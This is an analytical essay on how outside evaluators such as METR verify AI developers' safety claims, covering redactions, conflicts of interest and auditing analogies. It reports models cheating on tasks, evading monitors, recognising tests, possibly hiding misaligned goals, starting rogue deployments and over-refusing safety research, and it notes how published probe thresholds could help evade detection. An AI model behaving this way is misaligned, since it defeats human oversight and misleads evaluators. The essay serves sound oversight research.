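In February 2026, Anthropic sent METR a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. This time, one of the general claims referred to interpretability. Anthropic said that its alignment assessment had found no evidence of dangerous coherent misaligned goals, and that the assessment drew on interpretability investigations as well as simulated scenarios, monitoring and external testing. METR agreed with this claim in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, completed in March, but gave a verdict of "uncertain" on Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide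 misaligned goals from such an assessment.

The two verdicts are compatible, because finding nothing is only weak evidence that the goal is absent if the search would probably have missed it. METR was unsure how likely the search was to detect the goal, so it could not say how strong that evidence was.

METR does not appear to have examined the internals of any model for either sabotage review. Neither the evidence lists nor the process appendices mention METR reading activations, fitting a probe or steering a model. For Opus 4.6, METR received five passages Anthropic removed from the public report, a draft of the internal critique, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR mentions interpretability only when restating Anthropic's claim to have found nothing.

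Readers can't tell whether Anthropic refused to show METR activations or METR never asked to see them. METR's confidentiality rules may make this harder to find out. METR sorts information into six levels of sensitivity, has its staff refer to unreleased models by codenames such as "playful-panda", and warns them that confirming a lack of access can itself reveal information (METR, 2026). These are sensible precautions against leaks, but a reader of a review needs to know what the reviewer did not see, so a published statement of access should list what the developer refused as well as what it provided.

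METR's doubts about Opus 4.6 came from the model's behaviour. While measuring the models' abilities, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though it warned that its setup and detection methods had changed between the two. METR's preliminary results suggested that Opus 4.5 could sometimes evade monitoring with its written reasoning turned off, and METR expected the same of Opus 4.6. It also thought that models could recognise Anthropic's artificial scenarios. Anthropic's assessment had missed some mild misbehaviour, so METR reasoned that it could also have missed other, possibly worse, misbehaviour.

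METR nevertheless agreed that the overall risk was very low but not negligible. It added that its confidence rested partly on the public having already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Someone reviewing a model before its release would not have that evidence.

METR dropped several objections after private correspondence with Anthropic. One concerned Anthropic's report that Opus 4.6 was much less likely than earlier models to refuse tasks related to AI safety research. Such refusals had been especially common in the UK AI Security Institute's tests. METR objected that the improvement meant little without an explanation. Anthropic then explained the cause privately, and METR publicly withdrew the objection, but the explanation was not made public.

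Private disclosure did not always help Anthropic. The company told METR that its experiments with SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can secretly do a harmful side task, had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's score. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's ability to act covertly but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

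Anthropic revised its report in response to METR's first draft, and METR then removed two significant and six minor issues from its review. METR published reviews of both versions and recommends the review of the original. Publishing both seems better than publishing only the final review, because readers can see which weaknesses Anthropic had missed.

### A negative verdict and a report on four companies

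METR has also publicly rejected a developer's argument. Anthropic had based its view that Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher mainly on a survey of 16 staff, none of whom thought it soon could. Five of them had first answered that this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. In March, METR listed this as a minor issue because the follow-up might have put pressure on the respondents. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a section on automated AI research in another Anthropic report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of the survey's small sample and framing. For this review, METR had a non-public supplement that included the survey questions and some results of Anthropic's internal monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up its research.

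The same month, METR published its Frontier Risk Report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their best models and information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR ran its own evaluations and used the findings of a team that had tested Anthropic's defences from the inside. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments in February and March 2026, but could not have made them very hard to shut down.

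METR did more of its own testing here than in the sabotage reviews, and built its own argument instead of criticising a developer's. It still depended on the companies for facts about their monitoring. Whether agents have a motive depends partly on whether they have hidden goals, but METR investigated this through behaviour, written reasoning and information from the companies.

METR was open about the compromises involved. Any company could have withdrawn before approving the use of its information without the public knowing. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its assessment, avoided drawing attention to differences between the companies, and objected only to fairly serious redactions. It attributed some of this to its need for good relations with developers. METR stands by its conclusions, but the report may not include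 every criticism it could have made.

### Four tests for a redaction

METR assesses a developer's redactions by describing their scope, asking whether it agrees with the stated reason, weighing the developer's legitimate interests against the public's interest in transparency, and considering whether the hidden text is material to any of its disagreements with the report. In March 2026, it assessed the five passages missing from the public report on Opus 4.6 this way.

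Anthropic marked each of the five redacted passages with a footnote, so readers could see where text was missing. It gave intellectual property as the reason for four of the redactions and public safety for the fifth. METR found that one of the four passages contained no intellectual property, although it was commercially sensitive. It also thought the fifth footnote should have mentioned operational security as well as public safety.

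METR judged that disclosing any of the five redacted passages would have some downside for Anthropic without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk, though it thought Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little downside. The redacted text did not greatly influence METR's conclusions.

These tests give readers useful information about text they can't see, but they depend on METR's judgement and covered only what Anthropic removed from its report. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published what it disclosed only in private messages, such as the explanation for the fall in refusals. A report can therefore have very few redactions while important evidence stays private.

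Materiality also needs a broader definition than METR's, because redacted information can be essential to a point of agreement even when it has no bearing on any disagreement. In the 2025 review, the redacted estimates of computing power helped persuade METR that Anthropic was right about the models' abilities, and METR called them material to its assessment. METR advised Anthropic to summarise what it had removed. In the final report, Anthropic disclosed that it had given METR such an estimate, but not what the estimate was.

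### Who controls publication

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings without the company's editorial control. OpenAI promised them editorial independence a few days later. But in October, two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies worried that evaluators working inside one developer could take its secrets to another, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). The negotiators discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. Another person told Reuters that what developers regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with the evidence needed to judge a model's risk.

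Both companies disputed parts of this account. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports Anthropic's reply that evaluators it has worked with before decide for themselves what to publish, but that it keeps the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models work. That may be true of its current terms, but as recently as March it held a general veto over METR's review of Opus 4.6, though it did not use it. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removes confidential details, and that evaluators can tell readers when it has made large cuts.

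The arrangement Anthropic announced two days after the Reuters story gives METR more freedom. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, summarises Anthropic's announced terms. Six METR researchers get Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it does not reveal what was redacted.

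The parties set such terms themselves. When Anthropic announced its partnership with another evaluator, Accenture, in September, it acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026).

In November, METR published an even deeper investigation, into the speed of AI research at Anthropic. It did not concern interpretability, but it shows how much a developer may withhold when an outsider gets deep access. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR worked with Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. The data included training metrics, computing budgets, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one, according to a METR passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating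 Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic did this to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR listed in a table the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

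For a companion review, METR read a private version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, though not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2 and it called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was accurate as a central estimate, but it gave readers little idea how close the figure was to 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

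| METR's work | Could the developer block publication? | What could it remove? | What could METR tell readers about removals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage review, October 2025 | It reviewed the text first, on the informal understanding that it would only prevent leaks | Confidential information; it removed nothing from METR's text | Its opinion of the redactions in Anthropic's own report |
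| Opus 4.6 review, March 2026 | Yes | Sensitive information; METR reworded one minor issue | That a redaction had happened |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | No, but a company could withdraw its information by leaving | Any non-public information about itself | METR chose to mention only removals highly relevant to its conclusions |
| Embedded access, from October 2026 | No | Information in narrow categories fixed in advance | Whether it thinks a redaction is justified |
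| Research-speed assessment, November 2026 | Not METR's main conclusions about risk | Any non-public information | That redactions had happened, and whether its findings depended significantly on them |

Developers have largely given up the power to stop METR from publishing, which is progress, but they can still remove evidence from what it publishes. This mattered little in March, when METR did not rely much on the hidden text, but a great deal in November. The November assessment began in August, before Anthropic announced the narrower categories, so it may have followed older terms. METR's next publications will show whether the new terms make a difference.

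Anthropic says it wants evaluators to share evidence and reasoned conclusions about information the company can't publish. In November, the public got the conclusions but not most of the evidence. METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine them. Such evidence is the hardest to accept on a reviewer's word, because another expert might interpret it differently.

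### Why interpretability findings are hard to publish

Raw activations reveal a model's dimensions, and a list of results for each layer reveals how many layers the model has. Under METR's terms at Anthropic, the company could ask METR to remove either as information about architecture. This category is narrow for most purposes, but it could cover much of a report that checks an interpretability-based claim.

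Internal findings can also expose training methods. For example, descriptions of activations led Anthropic's researchers to badly translated training data, and that finding revealed some of what the company trains on. A competitor could use a comparison of checkpoints to learn which stage of training produced a useful ability. In the pilot review, Anthropic redacted details of how it filters data and trains models. A verifier investigating the origin of a hidden objective would probably have to discuss both.

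Published findings can also be misused. For example, someone could use a published refusal direction to disable a model's refusals. Outsiders usually can't alter a closed model's activations, but they could use what they know about the mechanism to look for prompts with a similar effect, and they could use the direction itself if they stole the weights. A published threshold for a deception probe could help someone keep a misbehaving agent's score below it. Future models may also learn from published findings. METR ends both of its sabotage reviews with a canary string, a unique code that lets developers find a document and keep it out of their training data, but this works only if developers look for the string.

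A verifier can often report a result without the risky details.

| Finding | What it could give away | What a verifier could publish |
|---|---|---|
| A probe at a particular layer | The model's dimensions | The error rates, with the layer's position as a fraction of the model's depth |
| A fault traced to training data | The data and how the company filters it | The kind of fault, and whether the company fixed it |
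| A change between checkpoints | The order and effect of training stages | Whether the result holds for the final weights |
| A direction that controls refusals | How to disable them | The change in refusal rate, and the result for an irrelevant direction |
| A monitor's threshold | How to stay below it | Detection and false-alarm rates on a secret test set |

Anthropic reports that its sparse autoencoder in Mythos Preview is about two-thirds of the way through the model. This relative position lets readers compare it with other work without learning how many layers the model has.

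Readers can use these summaries to judge how strong the evidence is, but not to repeat the analysis. The summaries leave out the most when the findings are exploratory. An AUROC can be reported in one line, but the case for a surprising hidden motive may consist of dozens of transcripts, descriptions and failed alternatives, any of which may contain confidential material.

Developers also choose which of their own findings to publish. A company could describe a reassuring probe in detail in its system card, then invoke trade secrets when a verifier wants to explain why the probe fails. A fair rule would bar a developer from redacting the kind of detail from a verifier's criticism that it published to support its own claim. This would extend Apollo Research's idea of parity from access to publication. A company might respond by publishing less, but it would then have less public evidence for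 its claim.

### Ways to check evidence that the public cannot see

Marking redactions is the easiest remedy, and every review should do it. Readers learn where text is missing, and the verifier can state whether its conclusions depend on that text. When they depend on it heavily, as in November, marking tells readers that they are relying on the verifier's judgement but doesn't help them check it. The verifier should then give two verdicts for each claim, one based on the public evidence alone and one based on all the evidence. If METR had to write "uncertain" for the public evidence and "agree" for all the evidence, readers would know how far its agreement depended on evidence they had to take on trust.

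The developer could also give the unredacted evidence to a regulator. A regulator with the necessary powers could act on a bad result, whereas METR can only report it. METR has suggested disclosure in tiers, with some information going only to government bodies, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries, according to a summary by the news aggregator PulseAugur. Mowshowitz thinks Congress should want to see the full November report and endorses a proposal to subpoena Anthropic.

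Disclosure to a regulator works well for a refusal direction, which nobody should publish but an official may need to know about. It works less well for a complicated probe result if the regulator has nobody who can tell a good control from a bad one. The public also has to trust the regulator instead of the verifier. METR acknowledged that disclosure rules might discourage developers from looking for risks. This is a particular concern for interpretability, because a company can avoid finding a hidden objective by not studying the model's internals.

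When experts might interpret the evidence differently, the best remedy is a second verifier. It would see the same material, write down its conclusions before reading the first verifier's, and publish how far they agree. If each verifier misses a serious flaw in an argument 30% of the time, and their misses are independent, both will miss it only 9% of the time. Their misses won't be independent if both rely on the same false statement from the developer. In the pilot review, for instance, a second reader of Anthropic's checklist would have seen the same mistaken answer about training pressure. The second verifier should therefore be able to ask its own questions and run some of its own analyses. Adding one team under the same confidentiality rules increases the risk of leaks fairly little, though the developer will object that more people would know its secrets.

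Delayed publication works for commercial secrets that lose their value. Details of a training method may matter a great deal to competitors this year and hardly at all in two years, so the developer could agree at the start to publish the full review on a fixed date. The delayed material would come too late to challenge the original decision to release the model, and some of it should stay secret for longer, such as a way to disable refusals in a model that people still use. But both the developer and the verifier would write more carefully if they knew others would eventually check their work.

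For this to work, outsiders must be able to confirm that nobody altered the review in the meantime. The verifier can publish a hash of the unredacted text on the day it releases the redacted version, just as a developer commits to a set of weights. If the verifier hashes each redacted passage separately, it should first add a long random string to each one. Otherwise, anyone could recover a hidden number by hashing the sentence with 1.95, 1.96, 1.97 and so on until a result matched.

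## The conflict of interest when a company judges its own understanding

Before a verifier sees any evidence, the developer's staff have chosen a method, decided when to stop looking and set the standard the result had to meet. The company gains from releasing the model sooner, and many of the staff own shares in it. These incentives can influence their choices even if nobody lies, so a researcher can sincerely believe a safety claim that they would have judged differently at a company with nothing to gain.

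### One release decision

A hypothetical company wants to release a model in six weeks. Its case for release includes the claim that the model has no hidden objective, and it asks its interpretability team to check that claim. Everyone on the team is honest and competent.

The team has two methods. One is an automated search that takes two days. In tests, it found 70% of planted faults and raised false alarms on 10% of sound models. The other is a natural language autoencoder, which sometimes produces alarming descriptions that take weeks to explain. The team picks the search partly because it knows the error rates, which is a good reason, and partly because the search fits the schedule. A company that chooses this way at every release will end up relying on methods that seldom cause delays, possibly because they seldom find anything.

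Suppose a developer's team searches a model for a hidden objective and the search raises an alarm. If 5% of such models have a hidden objective, about 73% of alarms are false, so the team sensibly searches again with new prompts. It would not have repeated the search if the first one had found nothing. The second search finds nothing, and the team attributes the first alarm to chance.

Repeating only the bad results changes the error rates. Say the team's habit is to repeat an alarm up to twice and to drop it after any clean run. A faulty model then fails only if three searches in a row catch it. If the searches are independent, the detection rate falls from 70% to

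0.7³ ≈ 34%

and a clean verdict leaves a 3.3% chance of a hidden objective, compared with 1.7% after a single clean search. Extra searches do help if the team fixes the rule beforehand. If it always ran three and went with the majority, the chance after a clean verdict would be 1.2%.

METR raised a similar objection to Anthropic's staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6, because Anthropic had followed up with the people who gave the worrying answer.

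The company requires the chance of a hidden objective to be below 2%. The team reports 1.7% because it uses the error rates for a single search. The correct figure is 3.3%, but nobody checks the arithmetic because 1.7% passes. Even if somebody did, the team might still get below the limit by changing the 5% starting estimate, which is a guess. With a starting estimate of 3%, the correct calculation gives just under 2%, and no one at the company could prove that 3% is wrong.

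The company reports the clean verdict and the error rates in the system card. The team thinks it has explained the first alarm, so it mentions it only in an internal note. Of two candidates for outside reviewer, one asks for activations and 20 business days, and the other offers to review the documents in a week. With the launch two weeks away, the company hires the second, who confirms every statement in the system card. A log of every search, including the alarm, would have exposed the mistake. The reviewer, who may be completely impartial, didn't ask for one, and the company had no reason to offer it.

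### Why the developer should still do the work

The developer's researchers have daily access to the weights, checkpoints and tools, and many of the people who know how to study a frontier model's internals work at a handful of companies. In-house researchers can examine a model during training, when a problem is easier to fix. They also publish findings that weaken their employer's claims. For example, Anthropic's researchers reported that the output of their natural language autoencoders contains false statements and omits suspicions that a model states in plain English.

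A developer also has its own reasons to avoid a disaster. A model that sabotaged its customers could ruin the company, and a larger disaster would harm its staff along with everyone else. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds a competitive reason, which he calls the "Race to the Top". Many recruits joined Anthropic because of some safety practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies then take more interest in the practice. He concedes that this works better for a leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. The strategy therefore gives Anthropic reasons both to be careful and to keep building stronger models.

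Self-interest also leaves a gap. Let G be what the company gains from a release, p the probability of a disaster, C the company's own loss if one happens, and E the loss to everyone else. A company that counted only its own losses would release the model when

G > pC

whereas one that counted everybody's losses would require

G > p(C + E)

If E is nine times C, the first company accepts ten times as much risk as the second. This comparison leaves out the model's benefits to the public, which would justify accepting more risk, and ignores that some executives do care about strangers. But E, unlike C, isn't limited to what the company and its owners have to lose.

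Their expertise makes the developer's researchers the right people to do the first analysis, but it is a much weaker reason to let the developer alone decide whether that analysis is good enough.

### Anthropic's safeguards

Anthropic does some of the leading work in interpretability and makes its own scaling decisions, so the conflict is easiest to study there. As one safeguard, its Alignment Stress-Testing Team looks for weaknesses in the company's safety arguments. The team wrote the critique of the 2025 sabotage report that METR saw in draft, and Anthropic later published it. Internal critics could well have caught the repeated searches in the example above, because they could ask for the logs. But they have the same employer as the people they criticise, and outsiders cannot tell which criticisms they decided not to press.

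The Long-Term Benefit Trust is further from the daily work. Its members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect a majority of its board. On 29 April 2026, Anthropic amended its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for training and releasing more capable models. According to Signal and Syntax's *AI Safety Verified*, a short online briefing, the change gave the Trust a bigger role in external review. The Trust can now request an outside review of a risk report, which would take that decision away from the executives who want to release the model.

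There appears to be no public record of the Trust using this power. Anthropic describes METR's reviews of its risk reports as work the company itself did with METR. The Trust may have had no reason to step in, or it may have asked questions privately. Until the Trust requests a review that management didn't want, or explains why none was needed, it is hard to know how much protection the power gives.

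### The November decisions

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, before the company trains it to behave as an assistant. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage on the delay, in which Amodei writes that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. No incident or suspected incident prompted the decision. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research, which makes models more powerful.

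Anthropic gave something up with both decisions, which makes its stated reasons more believable than if they had supported going ahead. How much it gave up is disputed. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Both could be right, since Amodei is describing the effect on Anthropic's lead and the forecasters are estimating the effect on danger to the public. In the group's reply, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) welcomes Amodei's essay but argues that AI research should pause as soon as possible, to buy time for an international agreement.

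January will be the more revealing test, because the company that chose the higher standard will then decide whether it has met it, and every further week of delay will cost more. The passage on the delay doesn't say what the standard is or which result would extend the wait. Amodei's broader promise has the same weakness. He believes AI can be built safely and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", but outsiders can't check whether the company's belief has changed.

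METR's embedded team was in the best position to check the grounds for the delay. It could have asked to see the new standard and the evidence that Anthropic fell short of it. There appears to be no published account of METR or anyone else doing so. The delay was also partly about protecting the weights, which security specialists would need to assess, but METR specialises in loss of control. If interpretability findings contributed to the decision, Anthropic hasn't made clear how.

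The 14-day wait could help a verifier only a little. It contains ten working days, half the minimum of 20 that Charnock and colleagues propose even for black-box access. A verifier who received the model on the first day and had tools ready could rerun a probe on new prompts and perhaps repeat a steering experiment. A search for hidden objectives would probably take longer.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

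OpenAI and Google DeepMind also leave these judgements to their own people. Under the frameworks they published in 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group advises OpenAI's leadership, and internal councils review Google DeepMind's plans for handling dangerous capabilities. OpenAI also has a board-level committee that can delay a release. All three companies belong to an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, whose *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) accepts that outside assessors can confirm whether a developer's conclusions are well supported. But under the report's approach, developers decide when and how deeply to engage those assessors, aiming for "the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals".

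OpenAI has let in more embedded assessors than its rivals. It lists protocols for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts and observing cool-off periods, and Apollo Research obtained the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers nevertheless think the programme falls far short of what Sam Altman promised. The protocols address the assessors' conflicts of interest fairly directly but do less about OpenAI's own, since OpenAI still decides what to do with the findings. In its principles for this kind of work, Apollo Research warned that embedded evaluations may achieve little if developers give the findings little weight.

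MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an August 2026 pilot in which AVERI tested Gemini, Google's main model, on prompts that Google was not allowed to see, so Google couldn't tune the model to them. Hardware attestation and agreed redactions of code kept each side's secrets from the other. But Google remained part of the chain of trust, and the pilot tested the model's answers, so it doesn't directly show whether Google's researchers interpret their own internal findings fairly.

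The conflict of interest over interpretability is greatest at Anthropic, partly because Anthropic cites interpretability more than other developers do. A company that never studies its model's internals can't exaggerate what it found there, but it deserves little credit for that.

### Who picks and pays the verifier

Outside verifiers also have interests of their own. Amodei pledged to admit embedded evaluators, whom he compared to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Four days after Altman matched the pledge, Gyges (2026) published a forceful attack on METR, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* Gyges argues that bank supervisors work for the government and have legal authority, whereas Anthropic can ask METR to leave.

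Gyges also objects to METR's social ties, size and funding. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to stand aside. METR has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR takes no cash from developers but accepts free use of their models, which could be worth millions of dollars. Gyges also traces a $10 million grant that METR received through the research organisation RAND to Coefficient Giving, a charitable funder whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to its president.

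METR's published policy addresses some of these conflicts of interest. METR reports that it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of frontier companies, or donations made at their direction. It commits to reducing conflicts where it can and disclosing the rest in its assessments. Its donors include foundations, individuals and the UK AI Security Institute, and it earns a small part of its income from a contract with the EU AI Office. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes the test METR applies to a conflict, which is whether a reasonable outsider would trust the assessment materially less if METR published the full details.

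Gyges's weakest argument is the one about the grant. Gyges admits to having no proof that anyone meant the money for METR, and a funder several steps removed has little control over what a reviewer writes about one probe. The complaint about staffing holds for supervising a whole company, which thirty-five people can't do, but a few of them could check one interpretability-based claim. Developers' power to end METR's access is a more serious problem. METR says its need for good relations with developers affected what it put in its Frontier Risk Report. It also publicly rejected one of Anthropic's arguments the same month, so dependence on access hasn't stopped it from criticizing developers. The influence is more likely to affect which criticisms a reviewer chooses to press.

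Anthropic's two published criteria for evaluators are expertise, including an understanding of how evaluations go wrong, and independence, which means holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. Accenture, the consulting firm that Anthropic announced as an embedded evaluator in September, fits the independence criterion poorly. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code among Anthropic's customers. Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither exists yet.

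Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Even if all of Anthropic's share went to Accenture, that would be $200 million a year, about 0.3% of Accenture's revenue of roughly $70 billion. Accenture as a whole could easily afford to lose the contract. But Faculty, the Accenture business that leads the work, may depend on it much more. Accenture would also presumably not want to damage its relationship with a company whose software it uses so widely.

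The open letter that the AI Evaluator Forum published on the day of Anthropic's Accenture announcement sets stricter conditions. Its signatories, who include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, say evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer. They ask each company to admit several organisations and let them disclose where they disagree with one another and with the company's staff. They also want evaluators to be able to speak directly to the company's board and to be protected from retaliation, including through funding that continues if their findings are unwelcome. Accenture would probably not qualify under these conditions. Several signatories run or work for evaluators, including METR and Transluce, so they have an interest in the arrangement they recommend, though most of the conditions would restrict them too.

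The forum's detailed standard, AEF-1, includes a checklist question on whether evaluation staff work for the developer at the same time. As Bak-Coleman points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), this misses people who have just left the developer or have a job offer from it. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks its authors about the previous 48 months. During METR's November assessment of Anthropic's research speed, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR disclosed the talks, but the correct answer to the checklist question was still "No".

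| Verifier | Developer it assesses | Ties |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic, OpenAI and others | No money from developers; free tokens; social ties |
| Transluce | OpenAI | In 2025, 6% of revenue from OpenAI employees and 32% from Anthropic employees, all as donations |
| Accenture | Anthropic | Anthropic pays it; largest deployment of Claude Code |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Anthropic invested in it in 2025 |

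The figures for Transluce come from its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, which bars staff from evaluating a developer that employs them or in which they or their close family have a significant financial interest. Transluce has never carried out a paid evaluation. METR would have had to refuse those donations. Still, Transluce's disclosure lets readers judge for themselves, and few organisations make that so easy.

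Goodfire's case is unusual because Anthropic, which has invested in it, competes with the company Goodfire assesses. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar Goodfire from doing the assessment. Bak-Coleman contrasts this with the rules of two American heart associations, which let an expert with ties to a competing product join the discussion but not vote on the recommendation. A developer could similarly let a verifier with such a tie investigate freely and have a different verifier give the verdict.

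### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

An experiment in India provides good evidence on whether such ties change what auditors report. The industrial state of Gujarat requires polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measure emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative on 473 factories over two years and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

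The researchers randomly selected about half of the factories, randomly assigned auditors to them, and paid those auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. They sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements, and in the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Auditors reported that 7% of the factories under the old system exceeded the limit for particulate matter in the air, but repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some auditors worked under both systems in the same year and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement was not simply due to the researchers finding more honest people. Factories under the new system also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

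This is much stronger evidence than an argument about personal connections, because the factories were otherwise alike and the researchers could check the readings. But the researchers changed selection, payment and checking together, so it is unknown how well pooled payment would have worked without the repeat measurements.

| Change in Gujarat | Version for AI | Where it is weaker |
|---|---|---|
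| Auditors assigned by lot | A public body assigns verifiers to developers | With so few of either, the same pair will soon meet again |
| Fixed fee from a central pool | A levy on developers pays for verification | Developers still control access and free tokens |
| Engineers repeat some measurements | A second team repeats part of the analysis | It can repeat a mistake in the method |
| Bonus for accuracy | A bonus for finding faults in a secret set of test models | It rewards skill at finding planted faults |

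Repeat measurements are the hardest part to apply to AI models. An engineer can measure the dust leaving a chimney with an instrument, but no equivalent instrument exists for hidden objectives. The closest substitute is testing on models with deliberately planted faults.

### Accountants and aircraft

Finance has a longer record, though no randomised trial of this sort. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work for it. After Enron collapsed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors of listed companies from selling those clients most kinds of consulting. It had a committee of independent directors choose the auditor, and made an audit firm wait a year before auditing a company whose finance chief had come from its audit team. It also created a public board, funded by a levy on listed companies, to inspect audits.

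Companies still pay their own auditors, though. In its 2023 inspections, the board found significant deficiencies in about 46% of the audits it reviewed, although it deliberately picks many of the riskier ones. An AI equivalent would start from a weaker position. Accountants have detailed rules about what counts as revenue, and they can ask a bank whether the cash is there. There is no agreement on what evidence would show that a model lacks a hidden objective, so an inspector would have trouble telling a careless interpretability audit from a reasonable one.

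The Boeing 737 MAX is a closer parallel to a company judging its own technology. The American aviation regulator lets manufacturers' employees approve parts of an aircraft on its behalf. In a 2016 survey of the Boeing employees who did this, 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure. During development, Boeing made a piece of flight-control software more powerful, and key officials at the regulator did not know. The software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. In 2020, Congress required the regulator to approve these employees individually and outlawed interference with their work.

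The conflict of interest is greater for AI developers than it was for Boeing, because Boeing's employees applied standards that a regulator had written, whereas AI developers mostly write their own. Failures are also easier to detect and trace in aviation. Investigators recovered the flight recorders and identified the faulty system within months, but a model's hidden objective might cause no visible failure for years, or might cause one that nobody traces back to it. However, an AI developer can give a verifier an exact copy of its model to test, and can withdraw a model from its own servers far more quickly than an airline can ground a fleet.

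### Remedies for the release decision

Thresholds that outsiders set in advance would have helped most with the hypothetical release. If a public body had fixed the 5% starting estimate, the 2% limit and the rule for repeating searches, the team would have had to report 3.3% or run three searches and accept the majority. Setting such thresholds requires few resources. But outsiders may choose badly, as the weak floors in Seth and Sankarapu's pilot protocol suggest, and a good threshold for this year's methods may be useless for next year's. The rules could let a developer propose changes if it does so publicly and before seeing any results.

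An assigned verifier would have stopped the company from choosing the one-week review, but it is difficult to find enough people who can do the longer one. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, thinks evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. A lottery that included unqualified firms could do more harm than letting the developer choose a good one. The assigning body could instead draw from a short list of teams that had found enough of the faults in a secret set of test models.

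Pooled funding should be affordable. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit with grey-box access costs $1 million or more. Four developers with three such audits each per year would need at least $12 million, not much more than the single grant to METR that Gyges complains about. A pool would make verifiers less afraid of losing money after an unfavorable report, but they could still fear losing access. If developers contributed voluntarily, they could also threaten to stop.

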